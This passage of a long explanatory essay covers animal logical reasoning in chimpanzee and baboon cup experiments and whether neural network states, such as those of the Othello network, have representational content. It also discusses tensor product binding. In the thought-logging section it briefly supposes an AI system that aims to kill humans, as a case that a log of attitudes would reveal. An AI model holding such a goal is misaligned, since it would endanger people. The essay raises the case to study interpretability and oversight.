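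Shalini Gautam, Thomas Suddendorf and Jonathan Redshaw added a version in which the experimenter opens a cup that does hold a reward and takes the reward away. The other cup in that pair must then be empty, so the right move is to switch to the other pair. In another test, with three cups, one reward is in a single cup and another is in one of a pair, so the single cup is the safe choice.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices that each account predicts, together with what Engelmann and colleagues found.

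| Test | Uses "or" and "not" | Marks every cup as possible | Makes one guess per reward | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups, one shown empty | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Three cups | 100 | 33 | 50 | 51 |
| Four cups, one shown empty | 100 | 33 | 50 | 48 |
| Four cups, food removed from one | 100 | 67 | 100 | 85 |

The chimpanzees' scores are close to those in the fourth column. Fourteen animals took the three-cup test and thirteen took the four-cup tests. In a control condition, the experimenter hid two rewards among four cups without pairing the cups. After seeing an empty cup, the chimpanzees chose the cup that would have been its partner on 29 per cent of trials, compared with 48 per cent when the cups were paired. The pairing evidently affected their choices, which is hard to explain if they merely marked each cup as a possible location.

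Perhaps the chimpanzees could reason logically but lost track of two pieces of food among four cups. Engelmann and colleagues tried to make the task easier by moving the cups closer together and leaving the empty one open as a reminder. Eight chimpanzees did this version and again chose the right cup on 48 per cent of trials. They still had to follow about 20 seconds of hiding and revealing, so lapses of attention may explain some of their errors.

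### Confidence instead of logic

An animal could also solve these problems by adjusting how confident it is that each cup holds food, as Rescorla's robots did with positions in a corridor. At the start of the four-cup test, each cup has a 50 per cent chance of holding food. When A turns out to be empty, the chance for B rises to 100 per cent and the other two stay at 50.

Engelmann and colleagues object that this explanation doesn't predict scores of about 50 per cent, but one version of it does. Animals in other experiments often divide their choices roughly in proportion to how likely each option is to pay off. A chimpanzee that did so here would choose B 100/(100 + 50 + 50) of the time, or half. The three-cup test gives the same figure. When the experimenter removes food from a cup, the chance that its partner holds food falls to zero, so the chimpanzee should always choose from the other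 pair. The single-guess account makes exactly the same predictions.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, used a simpler task to distinguish between the two accounts. A chimpanzee chose between two cups, one of which held a whole grape. The experimenter then offered half a grape in exchange for the chosen cup. On average, the nine chimpanzees took the half grape on 11 per cent of trials when they had seen where the whole one went, and on 53 per cent when they had not. An even chance of a whole grape is worth the same as a certain half, so they could reasonably be undecided. If they had treated their guesses as facts, they would have refused the offer equally often in both conditions.

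In the last experiment of the series, the chimpanzees also learned what was in the cup they had not chosen. They took the half grape on about 71 per cent of trials when the other cup had held the whole grape, and about 13 per cent when it had been empty. They therefore seemed to understand that food in one cup meant no food in the other.

These results count strongly against the single-guess account, but Jones and Call acknowledge that the results don't distinguish deduction from a change in confidence. The four-cup test doesn't either, because an animal that adjusted its confidence correctly and always chose the most likely cup would get every trial right without representing "or". Bermúdez has proposed another explanation without connectives, which relies on pairs of contrary properties, as Melis (2026) explains in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*. An animal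 might represent food as absent from a cup in the way it represents water as cold, without applying "not" to the thought that the food is there.

One older finding fits poorly with explanations based on either logic or graded confidence. In 2001 Call and Malinda Carpenter found that chimpanzees who had learned that food was in neither of two places usually still checked the third before choosing it. Neither a logical reasoner nor an animal whose confidence had risen to 100 per cent would have needed to look. But the chimpanzees may have checked anyway because it took so little effort.

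### Baboons, and apes with a control

The best results from monkeys come from Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon, who tested olive baboons in 2021. Four of nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. Each of the four then chose one cup from two pairs, saw what was in it and chose again from the remaining three. When the first cup was empty, the baboons chose the other cup in the same pair more often than chance would predict. Three of the four beat chance individually, and two of those three also chose that cup more than 50 per cent of the time, the most that the single-guess account allows. Ferrigno and colleagues concluded that monkeys can reason through the disjunctive syllogism.

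Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw responded in *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive "Or" Relations?* (2021) that the baboons did not make the companion inference. When a baboon found food in A, it should have concluded that B was empty and switched pairs, but the three successful animals switched only at chance level. Children between two and a half and four show the same pattern, whereas five-year-olds make both inferences.

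According to the commentary, the baboons may have treated the relation between A and B as an *inclusive* "or", which is also true if both A and B are. An inclusive "A or B" and "not A" still imply B, but "A or B" and "A" imply nothing about B. On this reading, the baboons' logic would be sound, and they would only have misunderstood how the experimenter hides food. Another possibility is that they tended to search beside the cup they had just opened, which would help them after an empty cup and hurt them after a full one. But this can't be all they were doing, because alone it would have pushed them below chance after a full cup.

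In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) gave both four-cup procedures to 19 apes at an English zoo: eight bonobos, six chimpanzees, three gorillas and two orangutans. When the experimenter opened the first cup, the apes switched pairs on 60 per cent of trials if it was empty and on 69 per cent if it held food. Random choice would have given 67 per cent in both cases, so they adjusted in the right direction, but only a little. When the apes opened the first cup themselves, a five-year-old orangutan did much better than the rest, switching on 8 per cent of trials after an empty cup and 90 per cent after one with food.

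She might have been following a rule such as "switch after finding food, stay after finding none". Jones and Call therefore added control trials in which both pieces of food went into the same pair, so an ape should now stay after finding food and switch after finding none. They tested nine apes that had shown some success before and six new chimpanzees in Edinburgh.

Performance on the original problem fell sharply when the control trials were mixed in. In those control trials, neither group responded reliably to what the first cup held. After seeing food removed, the Edinburgh chimpanzees correctly switched on only about 25 per cent of trials, while the chimpanzees in Uganda had done so on 85 per cent. The orangutan made some of the errors in the control trials that her supposed rule would produce.

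This weakens the case for logic in apes, but it is not good evidence that they lack it. In control trials where an ape chose first, it chose from the empty pair about 20 per cent of the time, although it had just watched both pieces of food go into the other pair. Avoiding that mistake requires no inference, so the apes were evidently struggling to keep track of the hiding, and an animal that has lost track of a premise can't draw the conclusion. Jones and Call themselves doubt that the four-cup task is a suitable test of reasoning in apes.

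Connectives such as "or" and "not" apply to any content, so a better test might check whether an animal's ability to exclude alternatives transfers from one kind of content to another. For example, an animal that had learned to exclude one of two hiding places might then, without further training, exclude one of two tools as broken or one of two rivals as absent. Separate systems for places, tools and rivals might each produce such exclusions, but immediate transfer would be some reason to think the systems shared an operation.

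### Chimpanzees who change their minds

The cup tasks give an animal conclusive evidence about where the food is. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues instead gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence. A chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one place, made a choice, received a second clue pointing to another place and chose again. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) describes seeing the food as the strong clue and hearing it as the weak one. A conference summary, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), reports two experiments in which 15 chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice when the weak clue came first.

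Graded confidence is enough to explain this, and calculating it requires neither "or" nor "not". Suppose a strong clue multiplies the odds of a box by nine and a weak clue by two. A chimpanzee that starts with no preference, then gets a strong clue for the first box and a weak clue for the second, ends up with odds of nine to two in favour of the first, or about 82 per cent, so it should keep its choice. If the clue for the first box is weak and the later clue for the second is strong, the odds are nine to two in favour of the second, and it should switch.

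A further, more demanding experiment involved 22 chimpanzees. A chimpanzee heard a box rattle and chose it, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or a picture of an apple. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice after seeing the stone or the picture, even though neither was direct evidence that the food was in the other place.

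To respond correctly to the stone, an animal must store both a level of confidence and some link between that confidence and the rattle. Otherwise it would have no reason to treat the stone as relevant. This link is a kind of structure, but it could be a causal model in which stones and apples both cause rattles. Once a stone turns up, an apple is less needed to explain the rattle.

Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent and weigh their evidence. If this means that chimpanzees think about their own beliefs, it conflicts with Bermúdez's view that such thinking requires language. But a chimpanzee could change its choice by thinking only about the box, the noise and the stone. Melis makes a similar point about the cup task. Christopher Krupenye, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the results suggest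 a complex awareness, but he takes no position on its form. The article, *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, adds that chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures.

### Subjects and predicates without connectives

An animal could lack "or" and "not" and still have thoughts with parts. Camp gives the example of a dog that often meets several other dogs, including Max and Otto. One day Max is aggressive and Otto is playful, so the dog avoids Max and plays with Otto. Another day Otto is aggressive and Max is playful, so it avoids Otto and plays with Max. But it responds a little differently to Max as a threat than to Otto as a threat, and something about how it treats Max stays the same whatever Max is doing.

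We could explain this with a separate, unstructured state for each combination, such as Max-as-threat and Otto-as-playmate. Camp objects that this would not explain the similarities in the dog's behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the dog can represent Max, Otto, threats and playmates, and combines these abilities. This argument resembles Fodor's argument from systematicity but is easier to apply to animals, because it starts from patterns in their behaviour.

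Danón uses the example to define an intermediate kind of content called *modest propositional content*. It can be true or false, and it has parts that the animal can reuse in other thoughts. Some parts refer to particular things and others attribute properties to them, as in "Max is a threat". But the animal need not be able to recombine the parts in every way that Evans's generality constraint demands, and it needs no connectives or counterparts of "all" or "some". Danón argues that several species probably have thoughts of this kind.

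The main alternative is *feature-placing content*, which represents that a feature is present without attributing it to any particular thing. "Noise here" is an example, and so is the English sentence "It is raining", which doesn't pick out an object that rains. Danón distinguishes two forms. In the unstructured form, a state such as "big, noisy, threatening!" has no separate parts. An animal with this state and another state we would describe as "big, red, edible!" has no single ability to represent bigness that it uses in both. In the structured form, the animal can reuse its representation of bigness in both states, but it still can't think of one individual as the thing that is big.

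Engelmann and colleagues offer an explanation of the cup tasks that is close to feature-placing. The chimpanzees might think only "food here" about one pair of cups and "food there" about the other. Seeing an empty cup would leave both thoughts in place, so they would choose between the pairs at random, while seeing a piece of food removed would cancel one of the thoughts. This explanation fits the chimpanzees' scores well, but it fits the half-grape results less well, because a location that covers two cups should then seem as good as a location with only one. When Jones and Call hid a grape behind a screen, chimpanzees accepted the half grape on about 10 per cent of trials with one cup and 37 per cent with two.

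Camp's example of the dog rules out the unstructured form more clearly than the structured one. If Max has a distinctive smell, the dog might think "that smell here, growling here" and run away, without thinking of Max as an individual who has the smell and does the growling. To test which it is, one could let a dog watch two puppies that look and smell alike, one of which snaps at it. If the dog kept track of the one that snapped as the two moved around, and avoided only that puppy, its representation would be hard to describe as a mere collection of features.

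Success would be evidence that the contents of the dog's thoughts involve reference and predication. The representations that carry those contents could still be like the spreadsheet rows that might explain object files, with one row for each familiar dog and nothing in it that means "or" or "not".

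## When an internal state of a neural network has content

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network and change any of them in the middle of a calculation. Nobody can change a dog's mental entry for Max and see whether the dog then runs from Otto, but researchers can do something close to this with a network. This makes networks a good place to test what gives an internal state its content, and whether language has anything to do with it.

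### Reading and editing a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored values called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for a given input is an *activation vector*. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, but nobody decides what the numbers in the middle layers should stand for.

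Researchers test whether those numbers carry some piece of information by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activation vectors as input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a layer produces the vectors (3, 1) and (4, 2) for two pictures of cats, and (1, 3) and (2, 5) for two pictures of dogs. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 for each cat and a negative number for each dog. A nonlinear probe is a small network, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

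A probe's high score proves little by itself, because the answer may already be predictable from the network's input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing the score with two others. The *floor* is the best possible score from some simple part of the input, and the *ceiling* is the best possible score from all of it. The gap between them is the *headroom*. A probe that scores 0.6 has recovered a quarter of the headroom if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but more than four fifths if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7.

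Even then, the probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers make an *intervention*, in which they change the activation vector, let the remaining layers run as usual and look at the output. The output has to change in the way we would expect if the represented fact had been different, since merely scrambling the numbers would also change it.

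### Information, use and error

Baker and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean when they call an internal state a representation. The state may carry *information* about something, meaning that the state depends statistically on that thing. The information may be *useful* for the system's goals. It may be in a *usable format*, which would allow the rest of the system to extract it. And the system may *actually use* it, so that the state affects what the system does. For example, a rat in a maze may have a brain state that carries information about the texture of the walls, but this information is useful for finding cheese only if the texture shows which walls the rat can climb.

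Some researchers call any state that carries information a representation. On this definition, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Baker and colleagues don't object, since different definitions suit different research projects. But information alone can't explain how a state could be wrong, as with the prism glasses and the frog's pellets. When a brain area responds to an electrical socket as it does to a face, we can call the response a mistake only if we assume that the area has a function, such as recognising people.

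Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the philosopher Harding gives information, use, and the possibility of misrepresentation as three conditions for representation in AI systems. Chalmers treats the third as a test that any theory of content should pass, and relies on information and use to determine what the content is.

None of these conditions mentions language. The condition about format requires only that the format suit whatever reads it. A language of thought would be one usable format, because its operations work only on representations with the right syntax, but a list of numbers may also suit the next layer of a network. The possibility of error does not seem to require language either. Although Davidson held that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, a state can be wrong even if nothing in the system recognises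 the mistake. If this is right, a network that has never received a sentence should be able to meet all the conditions.

### The Othello network

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with four discs in the centre at the start. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. The new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

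Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as C5, and had to predict the next square. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of any disc. The names of the squares were arbitrary symbols to the network, so they did not show that C4 is next to C5. Li and colleagues compare each game to a sentence with a vocabulary of 60 words, but a list of squares has no subjects, predicates or connectives.

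Training reduced the rate at which the network's top prediction was illegal from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The network can't have improved just by memorising particular games, because there are far too many possible games. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but nonlinear probes reduced this to 1.7 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself from the moves. The original study offers some evidence against this, since the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network.

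Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a linear probe could read the board with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy when it was trained to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. The choice of labels matters because the players take turns. Suppose one activation is 1 when the disc on D5 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. For a black disc, the activation will be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so multiplying it by a fixed weight can't reveal the colour.

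An example from the opening shows what an edit should do if the network uses this information. In the study's notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, the disc on D5 turns black, and White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. Suppose someone then edits the network's activations so that the probe reads D5 as white again. C6 is no longer legal, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal. No real game could produce this board, because Black's disc on C5 would have trapped nothing, so a network that could only continue familiar sequences would have no basis for predicting the new legal moves.

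Li et al. and Nanda et al. each tested many edits. For each edit, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then added the number of illegal moves among those predictions to the number of legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Average errors if predictions hadn't changed | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change one square, giving a board that could occur in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
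| Change one square, giving a board that could not occur (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The edited networks chose moves that suited the altered boards almost perfectly. Li and colleagues had to repeat each edit at several layers, because after a single edit the next layer tended to restore the original disc. This makes sense if the network keeps recalculating the board from the list of moves, which the edit does not change.

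The edits also make error possible in a clear sense. The network has received a game in which D5 is black, but its internal state has D5 as white, and its predictions go wrong in the way that mistake would explain. Errors that nobody had planted would also be worth finding. An accuracy of 99.6 per cent means about one wrong square for every four boards, but the probe might be at fault rather than the network. An illegal prediction that would have been legal on the board the probe read would be better evidence. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report that the network gives illegal moves little probability, although the figure rises to about 7 per cent near the end of the game. Their probes can tell legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move breaks, but Cao and colleagues leave the causes of these errors to later work.

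### How well the Othello results have held up

Other researchers have repeated the main finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work in which even a single-layer network developed a linear code for the board, although the code was stronger in deeper networks.

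The network does not always work out the complete board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could find them without the colour of every disc. The board representation still matters late in the game, since editing it there left an average of only 0.11 errors. The network also seems to work out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area, instead of one general procedure. That is no reason to deny that it represents the board, because people too can reach a correct belief by a mix of methods.

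Another network, which Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games, is a less convincing case. Nonlinear probes could read its boards with an error rate of about 9 per cent. But Cao and colleagues describe a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which this network failed to treat the same board as the same state. It would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same position. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones made most of the games it produced invalid. A network that represents the board should therefore both carry readable information about it and respond to the same board in the same way, however the players got there.

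### Networks trained on pictures, numbers and orbits

Li's network took a sequence of symbols as input, but an image classifier takes only pixels. Baker and colleagues describe a classifier that learned only to sort pictures by the type of object in them. A linear probe could recover the object's pose, meaning how it was turned, from the middle layers but not from the input or the output. The network had evidently turned information scattered across the pixels into a usable format. But an object's type doesn't depend on its pose, so the pose isn't obviously useful for the network's task. It may help later layers discount the angle, or it may be a by-product that they don't use. Distinguishing these possibilities would take an intervention on the network rather than a probe.

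Garg trained small networks only on numbers. Each example was a set of studies that measured the same effect, and the network had to estimate the effect from each study's result and noise level. The best weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ² measures the noise in its result and τ² measures how much the true effect varies between studies. A study with a σ² of 1 should count four times as much as one with a σ² of 4 if τ² is 0, but only about 1.3 times as much if τ² is 10.

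The networks never received τ² and had to infer it from the spread of the results. Probes of the largest network scored 0.64 for τ², where the data allowed at most 0.76. When Garg switched to examples in which noise accounted for more of the variation, the score fell to 0.34, but the maximum also fell, to 0.40, so the probe still recovered about 85 per cent of what could be inferred from the data. On the original type of example, the network's estimates were also within 3 per cent of the best accuracy possible when τ² is known. This would be difficult to achieve without using τ² in some form, although editing the network's internal state would be a more direct test.

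*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests trained networks without probes or edits, by giving them a small amount of new information and examining how they extrapolate from it. One network had learned to predict orbits, even in solar systems that were new to it. But it didn't extrapolate easily to problems about Newton's forces, as a network that represented those forces should have. The extrapolations of networks trained on Othello depended more on which moves were legal than on where the discs were. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence about which features of the world a network represents.

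### What training can make a state represent

Even if a network uses a state, we may be unsure what the state represents. The activations for D5 affect which moves the network outputs as legal, so perhaps they represent something about the next move and nothing about a disc.

According to one theory, a state's content depends on the function it acquired through training. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, which starts by defining success for a system. A successful outcome is the kind reinforced by the process that made the system's behaviour persist. That process may be natural selection, the behaviour's contribution to keeping the system going, or learning from feedback. In the Othello network, training kept the weights that led to good predictions. The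 activations for D5 helped with this when they matched the disc on D5, which is a reason to say that they represent the disc and are wrong when they don't match it.

The network plausibly represents both the discs and the legal moves. Its tendency to extrapolate from legal moves seems to support the rival answer, because two positions can have different discs but the same legal moves, and a network that treats them alike might represent only the moves. But it is hard to see how a summary of the legal moves could explain the effects of the edits. Changing one square removed some moves and added others, as the rules require, even on boards that never occurred in training. The network may extrapolate more readily from the moves because they are closer to what training rewarded.

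### Newman's objection

Another theory explains content by a match in structure. An internal structure corresponds to an external one if we can pair their members so that a relation among the internal members mirrors a relation among the external ones. Williams gives the example of a study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activation vectors for colour words with a standard scheme for describing colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar vectors. The match was modest but better than chance.

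Such matches are too easy to find. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if any relation counts, a collection can have any structure that its number of members allows. For example, we can pair five units in a network with five towns in any way we like. If we call two units "linked" when there is a road between their towns, the links mirror the roads perfectly, but only because we defined them to. There are 120 such pairings, so the same units would provide 120 perfect maps.

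Defenders of the theory reply that only the correspondences a system exploits give its states content. Williams divides this into two requirements. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Shea imagines that neurons differ slightly in colour, and that the differences happen to mirror something in the environment. The colours would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the correspondence must help explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might respond to differences between those patterns. The patterns still wouldn't represent the distances between the asteroids, because the correspondence wouldn't help explain how the frog gets food.

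One correspondence in the Othello study may fail the first requirement. When Li and colleagues plotted the vectors that their probes used for each square, the vectors for neighbouring squares formed a shape somewhat like the board. The edits don't show that this shape is an inner picture of the board, because they changed one square at a time and didn't test whether the network uses the distances between these vectors. Probes of an untrained network also produced a jumbled version of the grid.

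Some language models are sensitive to relations between their vectors. In a study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, a model answered a question about the capital of Poland partly by adding a vector in its middle layers. When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this mechanism is at most part of how the model works.

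The second requirement is harder to meet for a model that has only received text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It could send a sensible reply about coconuts without being able to connect the word "coconut" to any coconut. The match between colour words and colours could likewise be a side effect of how people use the words. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that mirror the colours, a model that captures only those patterns will mirror the colours too.

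Williams thinks that whether a language model represents the world depends on how it learned. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard. If the model still gives "Warsaw" as the capital, it is wrong if its task is to answer questions correctly, but right if its task is to predict the next word that people would write. Initial training on text reinforces predicting the likely next word, even when the resulting statement is false. Later training often uses people's ratings of answers, which can depend on whether the answers are true. Correspondences between the model's internal states and the world might then help to explain its success, and Williams takes seriously the possibility that some text-only models represent the world in this way. The worry about these models is how a system trained on language could represent anything else, which gives no reason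 to think that content requires language.

### A thermostat's goals and a log of attitudes

Chalmers wants to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, but he allows for states much simpler than human beliefs and desires. A *generalised propositional attitude* can have content that isn't structured like a sentence, such as a set of possible worlds or an arrangement in space. A mouse with an inner map of places and a bee that senses its surroundings both have such attitudes. Even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Chalmers also counts the Othello network's states, because probes can read the board from them and editing them leads to moves that suit the edited board.

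Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards *thought logging*, building a system that lists an AI system's most important attitudes over time. For example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move and then makes it. A list of active concepts would be much less informative, because the concepts *kill* and *humans* might be active both in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to. The log also has to distinguish goals from judgements, since a system may represent an earthquake because it expects one or because it wants one.

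Nobody can yet keep a full log of a system's attitudes. Such a log might have to be infinite, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests recording only active or important attitudes. Existing probes also need separate training for each proposition, on examples where the right answers are known. Those answers are unusually easy to get for Othello, because a short program can calculate the board from the moves. It is less clear how to get them for a system's goals.

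The entries in a log would be sentences, but they need not describe states that are sentences. Chalmers says the project doesn't require a language of thought. The entry "D5 belongs to the opponent" would describe the Othello network much as "28 degrees" describes the air. Some useful entries may not correspond to any single state, such as the entry that Dennett's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early.

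### Content without a mind

A thermostat can represent the temperature without being aware of it. Chalmers introduces generalised attitudes partly to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, and treats whether they have genuine beliefs as a separate question. Baker and colleagues agree that a system could have representations, and even use them, without having a mind or understanding anything. People can also represent things without being conscious of them. Patients with *blindsight*, which is caused by damage to the visual areas of the brain, respond to things they say they can't see.

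The term "world model" can blur this distinction. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. The Othello network arguably has one in this sense. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who cited the Othello work in arguing that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. The paper accepts that the edits reveal a learned representation with a role in prediction, but argues that calling it a world model doesn't establish any further kind of understanding. This seems right, because the edits are evidence about how the network represents the positions of the discs, and their results would have been the same whether or not the network understood what a game is.

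A sceptic can go further and deny that the network's states have any content of their own. On this view, the states are only numbers, and the content comes from the researchers who labelled the squares. People do see intentions and feelings that aren't there. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall an experiment in which viewers of a cartoon took moving triangles and circles to be chasing and fighting one another. They also describe the *ELIZA effect*, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with empathy because of superficial features of its replies.

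The case for content in the Othello network doesn't rest on observers' impressions, because an edit to one square changes the network's predictions whether or not anyone interprets it. Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as whatever process it feeds into during a task. Here, that process is the later layers of the network. A sceptic can reply that everything the network does follows from arithmetic. Chalmers grants that an arithmetical explanation may be possible in principle but thinks it would miss generalisations. The arithmetic predicts the effect of each edit separately, while the hypothesis that the network represents the board explains why thousands of different edits all lead to moves that suit the altered boards.

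The source of a standard doesn't seem to matter, as long as the standard actually shaped the system. The sceptic might also object that engineers chose what counts as a good prediction, whereas nobody chose what counts as food for a frog. But people also choose the tasks when they train rats, and a rat that has learned where the experimenter puts the cheese can still be wrong about where it is.

The sceptic has a stronger case about the details. If we mirrored the whole board, or swapped the names of the two colours, the lists of moves would be the same. Nothing in the network's training could therefore make a state represent that a disc is white, or that it lies to the left of another, so those parts of the description come from us. But in the mirrored game the same discs would still trap one another and the same squares would be empty, so a description of who holds which square doesn't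 depend on our choice of labels in the same way.

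## The form of representations inside neural networks

The edits to the Othello network are good evidence that its internal states represent the discs on the board, but they reveal little about the format of those states. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that networks fall short as models of the mind because of the format of their representations. Theories they called classical, including Fodor's own, hold that mental representations are built from meaningful parts. Connectionist theories describe the mind as a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. These theories also include mental representations, but don't require them to have such parts.

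This objection leads to a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) lays out and then disputes. According to the dilemma, if a network only associates representations that have no parts, it cannot explain much of cognition. If it processes complex representations, it may show how a brain could implement a symbol system, but it adds nothing to our understanding of cognition itself.

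A network with one unit for the thought that cats chase dogs and another for the thought that dogs chase cats would not explain systematicity. A network with reusable codes for cats, dogs and chasing, and a way of arranging them, could explain it, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would call this a language of thought implemented in a network. In 1988 this was largely an argument about what networks could do in principle. Researchers can now look inside trained networks for reusable parts and check whether they behave like symbols.

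### Who chases whom

The simplest way for a network to represent several things at once is to add their vectors together. Suppose the vector for cats is (1, 0) and the vector for dogs is (0, 1). Ignoring the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both get the code (1, 1), because addition ignores order. To tell them apart, a system has to represent which item goes with which position, as well as which items are present. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*.

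*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) proposed a way to encode which item fills which position in a sentence. Each item, or *filler*, and each position, or *role*, has a vector. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a grid of numbers, called their tensor product, which binds the filler to the role. The sum of these grids represents the whole sentence.

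Let the vector for subject be (1, 0) and the vector for object be (0, 1). The top row of each grid is the filler's first number times the role's vector, and the bottom row is the filler's second number times that same vector.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dogs as object | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Dogs as subject | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
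| Cats as object | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum: "dogs chase cats" | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two sentences now have different codes. To find who does the chasing, we multiply each number in a row by the matching number in the subject's vector, then add the results for that row. For "cats chase dogs", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. Together these make (1, 0), the vector for cats. For "dogs chase cats", the same steps give (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

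With these simple vectors, each cell of the grid stands for one pairing, but the method doesn't depend on this. Let cats be (2, 1), dogs (1, 3), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). The grid for "cats chase dogs" then has the rows (3, 1) and (4, −2), and every number in it mixes contributions from cats and dogs. Multiplying the grid by the subject's vector gives (4, 2), twice the vector for cats, and multiplying it by the object's vector gives (2, 6), twice the vector for dogs. The doubling comes from the length of the role vectors and is easy to undo. Recovery is exact as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

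A network could also tell the sentences apart by using an unrelated code for each pairing of noun and position, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. With 300 nouns and 12 positions, it would need 3,600 codes, whereas tensor products need only 312 vectors and a rule for multiplying them.

Tensor products have at least two of the six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for in a language of thought. They have role-filler independence, because the vector for cats is the same whether the cats chase or flee. They also have separable parts in a slightly unusual sense. The parts don't occupy separate regions of the grid, but subtracting the grid for cats-as-subject leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Whether trained networks use anything like these codes is an empirical question.

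### Replacing a network's codes with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by replacing networks' own representations with tensor products and checking whether the networks still worked. Their simplest case is a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into a single vector, which its decoder uses to produce the reversed list.

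1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are letters and the roles are positions in the list.
2. They fit a formula to the encoder. The formula adds up tensor products, then stretches, rotates and shifts the result into a vector of the right size. A training program adjusts the filler and role vectors until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. They remove the encoder, give the formula's vector to the unchanged decoder, and count how often it produces the whole list correctly.

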